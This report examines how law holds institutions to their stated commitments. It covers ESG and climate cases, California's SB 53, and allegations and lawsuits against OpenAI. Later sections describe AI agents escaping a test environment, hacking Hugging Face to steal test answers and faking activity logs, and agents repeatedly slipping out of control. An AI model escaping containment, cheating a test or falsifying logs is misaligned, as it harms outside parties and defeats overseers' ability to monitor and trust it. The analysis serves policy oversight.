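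The SEC concluded in September 2023 that DWS had marketed itself as a leader in environmental, social and governance (ESG) investing while failing, between 2018 and 2021, to carry out parts of its own ESG policy. The firm's American subsidiary paid a $19 million penalty. In April 2025 Frankfurt prosecutors fined DWS €25 million over similar claims. Staff did not consistently apply the policy, which is ordinary policy-practice decoupling, but this became unlawful because DWS had told clients that they did.

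Investigators can read internal documents that staff wrote without expecting outsiders to see them, and they can question people under oath. The documents can show what managers knew on the day they made a statement, which historians usually have to infer from timing. But much of what investigators collect stays confidential unless the case goes to trial, so the public may learn only the conclusion.

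### Climate claims in France and the European Union

Three environmental groups sued the oil company TotalEnergies in March 2022 over how it advertised its climate plans. On 23 October 2025 a Paris court ruled that some statements on the company's French website were misleading commercial practices. The statements presented TotalEnergies as a major player in the energy transition that aimed for carbon neutrality by 2050. The court compared them with the company's conduct, which included plans to produce more oil and gas, and found that consumers could be misled about the extent of the company's commitment.

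The court ordered TotalEnergies to remove the statements within a month or pay €10,000 for each day of delay, and awarded each group €8,000. It rejected the complaints about how the company had described natural gas and biofuels. TotalEnergies could comply with the order by deleting a few sentences, without reducing its oil production.

The judgment shows that a court can find a distant target misleading long before its deadline. The court could judge the impression TotalEnergies' statements gave consumers at the time, so it did not have to predict whether the company would be carbon neutral in 2050.

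European Union Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, makes environmental claims easier to challenge. A company may not tell consumers that a product is climate neutral if the claim is based on carbon offsets. It may not use general terms such as "environmentally friendly" unless it can show recognised, excellent environmental performance. A claim about future environmental performance needs a detailed and realistic public plan with measurable, dated targets, and an independent expert must check progress regularly and publish the findings.

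The last requirement addresses several of the weaknesses researchers have found in corporate pledges. A company that stopped reporting on a target, as 320 firms did with their 2020 targets, would now have trouble continuing to advertise it to European consumers. The directive does not set a minimum level of ambition for targets or require companies to have them.

### Governments' duties on climate change

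Consumer law does not apply to a government's climate pledge, but the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, held unanimously in an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 that states have legal duties to protect the climate. These duties arise under treaties and under customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. The General Assembly had requested the opinion after a campaign led by Vanuatu.

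The court found legal requirements for the content of nationally determined contributions, which governments had often treated as their own choice. Each plan must reflect a country's highest possible ambition, and the plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. A government must also make serious efforts to carry out its plan. It can be in breach if it fails to take reasonable measures towards its target, but not merely because it misses the target.

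On this reasoning, a country could beat its target and still be in breach because the target was too weak. A country that left the Paris Agreement would still have duties under customary law. The court also said that a state can be responsible even when many others contributed to the same harm. This weakens the excuse that no single state is responsible for missing a collective target, such as the Aichi targets.

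The opinion is not binding, and it did not find that any particular country had broken the law. Its practical effect will depend on whether national and international courts adopt its reasoning in later cases.

### What California requires of AI developers

California was the first American state to pass a law that makes AI developers follow their own safety policies. The law, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

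| What a large developer must do | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | The developer writes it and can change it, publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days |
| Publish a report with each new model, summarising the risk assessments it made under the framework | It can redact trade secrets and security details but must describe and justify the redactions |
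| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework | Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Only four types of incident count, and the reports are exempt from public records law |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using its models internally | These are also exempt from public records law |

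Under SB 53, a developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights. The law does not set the thresholds or specify what a developer must do on reaching them. A company that dropped a promise to pause could comply by publishing the revised framework and explaining the change.

The law also helps the state get information from inside companies. It bars retaliation against employees who manage the most serious risks if they report violations to the attorney general, and requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years.

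The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million, which is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Only the attorney general can sue. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators made an earlier draft less strict by reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million, adding the good-faith exception and limiting some types of incident to those that cause actual harm.

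### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 several times. No court has ruled on the accusations, and OpenAI denies them.

The first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. As Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards to prevent models with that rating from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

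OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its staff.

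The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The good-faith exception in SB 53 covers false or misleading statements, but not the separate duty to comply with the framework. A court that read the framework as the Midas Project does could therefore find a violation even if OpenAI sincerely believed its own interpretation, though its good faith might still reduce the penalty.

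The September allegations depend less on interpretation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI says it will assess each new model for four risks, including loss of control, and place it in one of three tiers for each risk. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

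OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices fit regulatory requirements. The Midas Project pointed out that the older framework does not assess loss of control.

Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing, but not why they are missing. If OpenAI never assigned them, it seems to have departed from its framework. If it assigned them privately, it may have failed to summarise its assessments when it released the models. It could also argue that the older assessments serve the same purpose, though that argument would be hard to make for a risk they do not cover. The attorney general could find out which explanation is right by demanding the records.

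### An intrusion the law did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to try to steal the answers to a test. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI itself made the incident public. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

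Three of the law's four types of incident require serious harm, and the attack on Hugging Face caused none of the harms they cover. The three types are theft or misuse of model weights that causes death or injury, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic" event, meaning one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

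The remaining type covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs during a test of hacking ability, so a lawyer could argue that this definition applied, though the state evidently did not think it did.

The public therefore depended on OpenAI for the details. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but the two groups agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Their inquiry covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged seeing irregular activity in May. An attorney general investigating the same events does not have to accept such conditions.

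State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after technology companies and several members of Congress objected. Wiener has an interest in saying that he was right, and nobody can know whether an audit would have found the weakness in time. But SB 53 is narrower and left the state without a report on the attack, which the law's authors would have wanted to know about.

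### OpenAI's changing position

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, Lehane (2025) wrote to the governor on OpenAI's behalf. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane asked California to treat developers as complying with its requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law lets the state accept federal rules only in place of its incident-reporting requirements, and only if the federal rules are roughly as strict or stricter.

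A year later, on 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the proposal would extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The law would then cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, as the attack on Hugging Face did. The Next Web adds that OpenAI had already backed stronger versions of the law in New York and Illinois.

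OpenAI had a new reason to want this, because the attack had shown that a model can do damage before its release. It also had something to gain. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI company, as saying that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Start-ups would face those costs only if the new rules covered them, and most of SB 53's present duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

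The request is also consistent with a sincere collective action argument, but making it required little of OpenAI, and California's legislature was in the last days of its session. The Next Web notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor models in training if the amendments failed. A public promise to monitor them anyway would have been better evidence of sincerity than the request.

### Suits and investigations over AI safety claims

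SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, but California could still use older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated the Hugging Face attack, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November 2026. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law.

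California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, even though it had missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The state also says OpenAI did not follow its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) identifies the continuous monitoring described in the Preparedness Framework as one of those policies. A safety framework can therefore be evidence in court of what a company told the public, independently of SB 53.

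According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI told the office during the investigation that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Scorecards and outside reviews had not uncovered this. The figure comes from the state's side of the case and does not show how serious the incidents were. The state also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, so even a legal order may not quickly produce the most important documents.

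OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. Other developers have disclosed similar incidents, so this objection may be fair, but it is not a defense against the allegation that OpenAI's own statements were misleading.

Headwaters Wire reports that California is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as separate violations, the maximum would be $400,000. If it counted every user whom a misleading statement had reached, the total could be billions of dollars. California can also ask the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, which could matter more than the money.

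Other states have sued over ChatGPT's effects on its users, beginning with Florida in June 2026. Florida's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that the product was safe, and the state wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. They accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, endangering children and misleading consumers about its safety, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

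These suits concern a product that millions of people use, whereas the California case is about experiments inside the company. A court could find that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT without learning anything about its control of experimental models, or the reverse.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but declined to say more, according to *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026). *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites an ABC News report that the commission is looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts. By mid-October the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (Washenko, 2026). It has not identified any statement that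 it considers false.

It also planned to request information from METR, according to Bot Mutiny. A regulator could use evaluators with inside access to get evidence that a company would rather keep private, which might make companies more cautious about admitting them.

Private groups can sometimes sue too. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies of violating California's Unfair Competition Law. They could not have sued under SB 53, which only the attorney general can enforce.

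### Whether liability teaches institutions to promise less

If a company can be liable for a misleading promise but not for staying silent, its lawyers may advise it to promise nothing. The theory of silence under scrutiny predicts this for some firms, and there is evidence of it. In June 2024, Canada began requiring companies to have adequate evidence for their environmental claims. The Pathways Alliance, a group of the country's largest oil sands producers, promptly removed almost everything from its website, saying the new rules were too uncertain. In its November 2025 budget, the Canadian government proposed withdrawing parts of the rules, partly because some companies had slowed or reversed their environmental efforts.

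An institution that lowers its claims can also be making them more accurate. In its report for 2020, DWS said it took environmental and social factors into account in managing €459 billion of its assets. A year later, with investigations under way, it used a stricter definition and reported €115 billion, which was a more useful figure for its clients.

Whether the threat of liability helps outsiders overall depends on which institutions stop making promises. In the earlier example of an easy pledge, 90% of sincere institutions and 60% of the others pledged, which raised the chance of sincerity from 50% to 60%. If the threat of liability reduces those shares to 60% and 10%, 35 of every 100 institutions pledge instead of 75, but a pledge now raises the chance of sincerity to 86%. If liability mainly deters careful institutions, which are more likely to employ cautious lawyers, pledges become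 less informative, as they can when critics punish every shortfall.

The details of a law affect which companies stop making public commitments. An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, like the one in SB 53, protects a sincere company that turns out to be wrong. The European requirement for a public plan and outside checks is less of a burden for a company that was going to make a plan anyway. Penalising every missed target would deter ambitious companies, as well as dishonest ones, from setting targets.

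SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework, so they can't stay silent, but they can still write a cautious one. OpenAI's reply to the September allegations suggests one way they might do this, which is to keep one document for the law and another for real decisions. If that becomes common, outsiders will learn less from the legally binding text about how a company works. The law has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to tell whether it is making frameworks weaker.

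### Slow cases, settlements and narrow laws

The TotalEnergies case took three years and seven months to reach a judgment. At that pace, a court would decide California's case against OpenAI in mid-2030. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra two months later, so a ruling on the company's testing in 2026 might describe practices it had long abandoned. A court can sometimes order a company to stop a practice before the trial, but it needs evidence quickly, and the company holds most of it.

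Many cases end without a court deciding what happened. DWS's American subsidiary, for example, settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the agency's findings. Companies often settle because a trial would be expensive or embarrassing, and regulators often settle because they might lose. The size of a settlement is not a reliable measure of guilt, since a rich company may pay a large sum to end a weak case.

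| Stage of a case | What an outsider learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation by a private group | Somebody has compared the documents and thinks the company broke a rule | The Midas Project's claims about OpenAI |
| Investigation | A regulator thinks the matter is worth examining | The FTC's inquiry into AI companies |
| Complaint | Government lawyers believe that they can prove their allegations | California's suit against OpenAI |
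| Settlement | The company preferred paying to fighting; the regulator may publish its findings | The SEC's case against DWS |
| Judgment | A court has heard both sides and decided, though a higher court may disagree | The Paris ruling on TotalEnergies |

Several suits are not necessarily independent pieces of evidence. The eight states coordinated theirs. Attorneys general in most American states are elected and can benefit from suing an unpopular company, and seven of the eight who sued are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The suits may still be well founded, but an evaluator should examine the documents they make public rather than count the suits.

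A company can win in court without having kept its promises. The judge may have found that the law did not cover its conduct, that the statement was too vague or that the wrong party sued. Even if California's official is right that SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would still have lost control of hundreds of agents.
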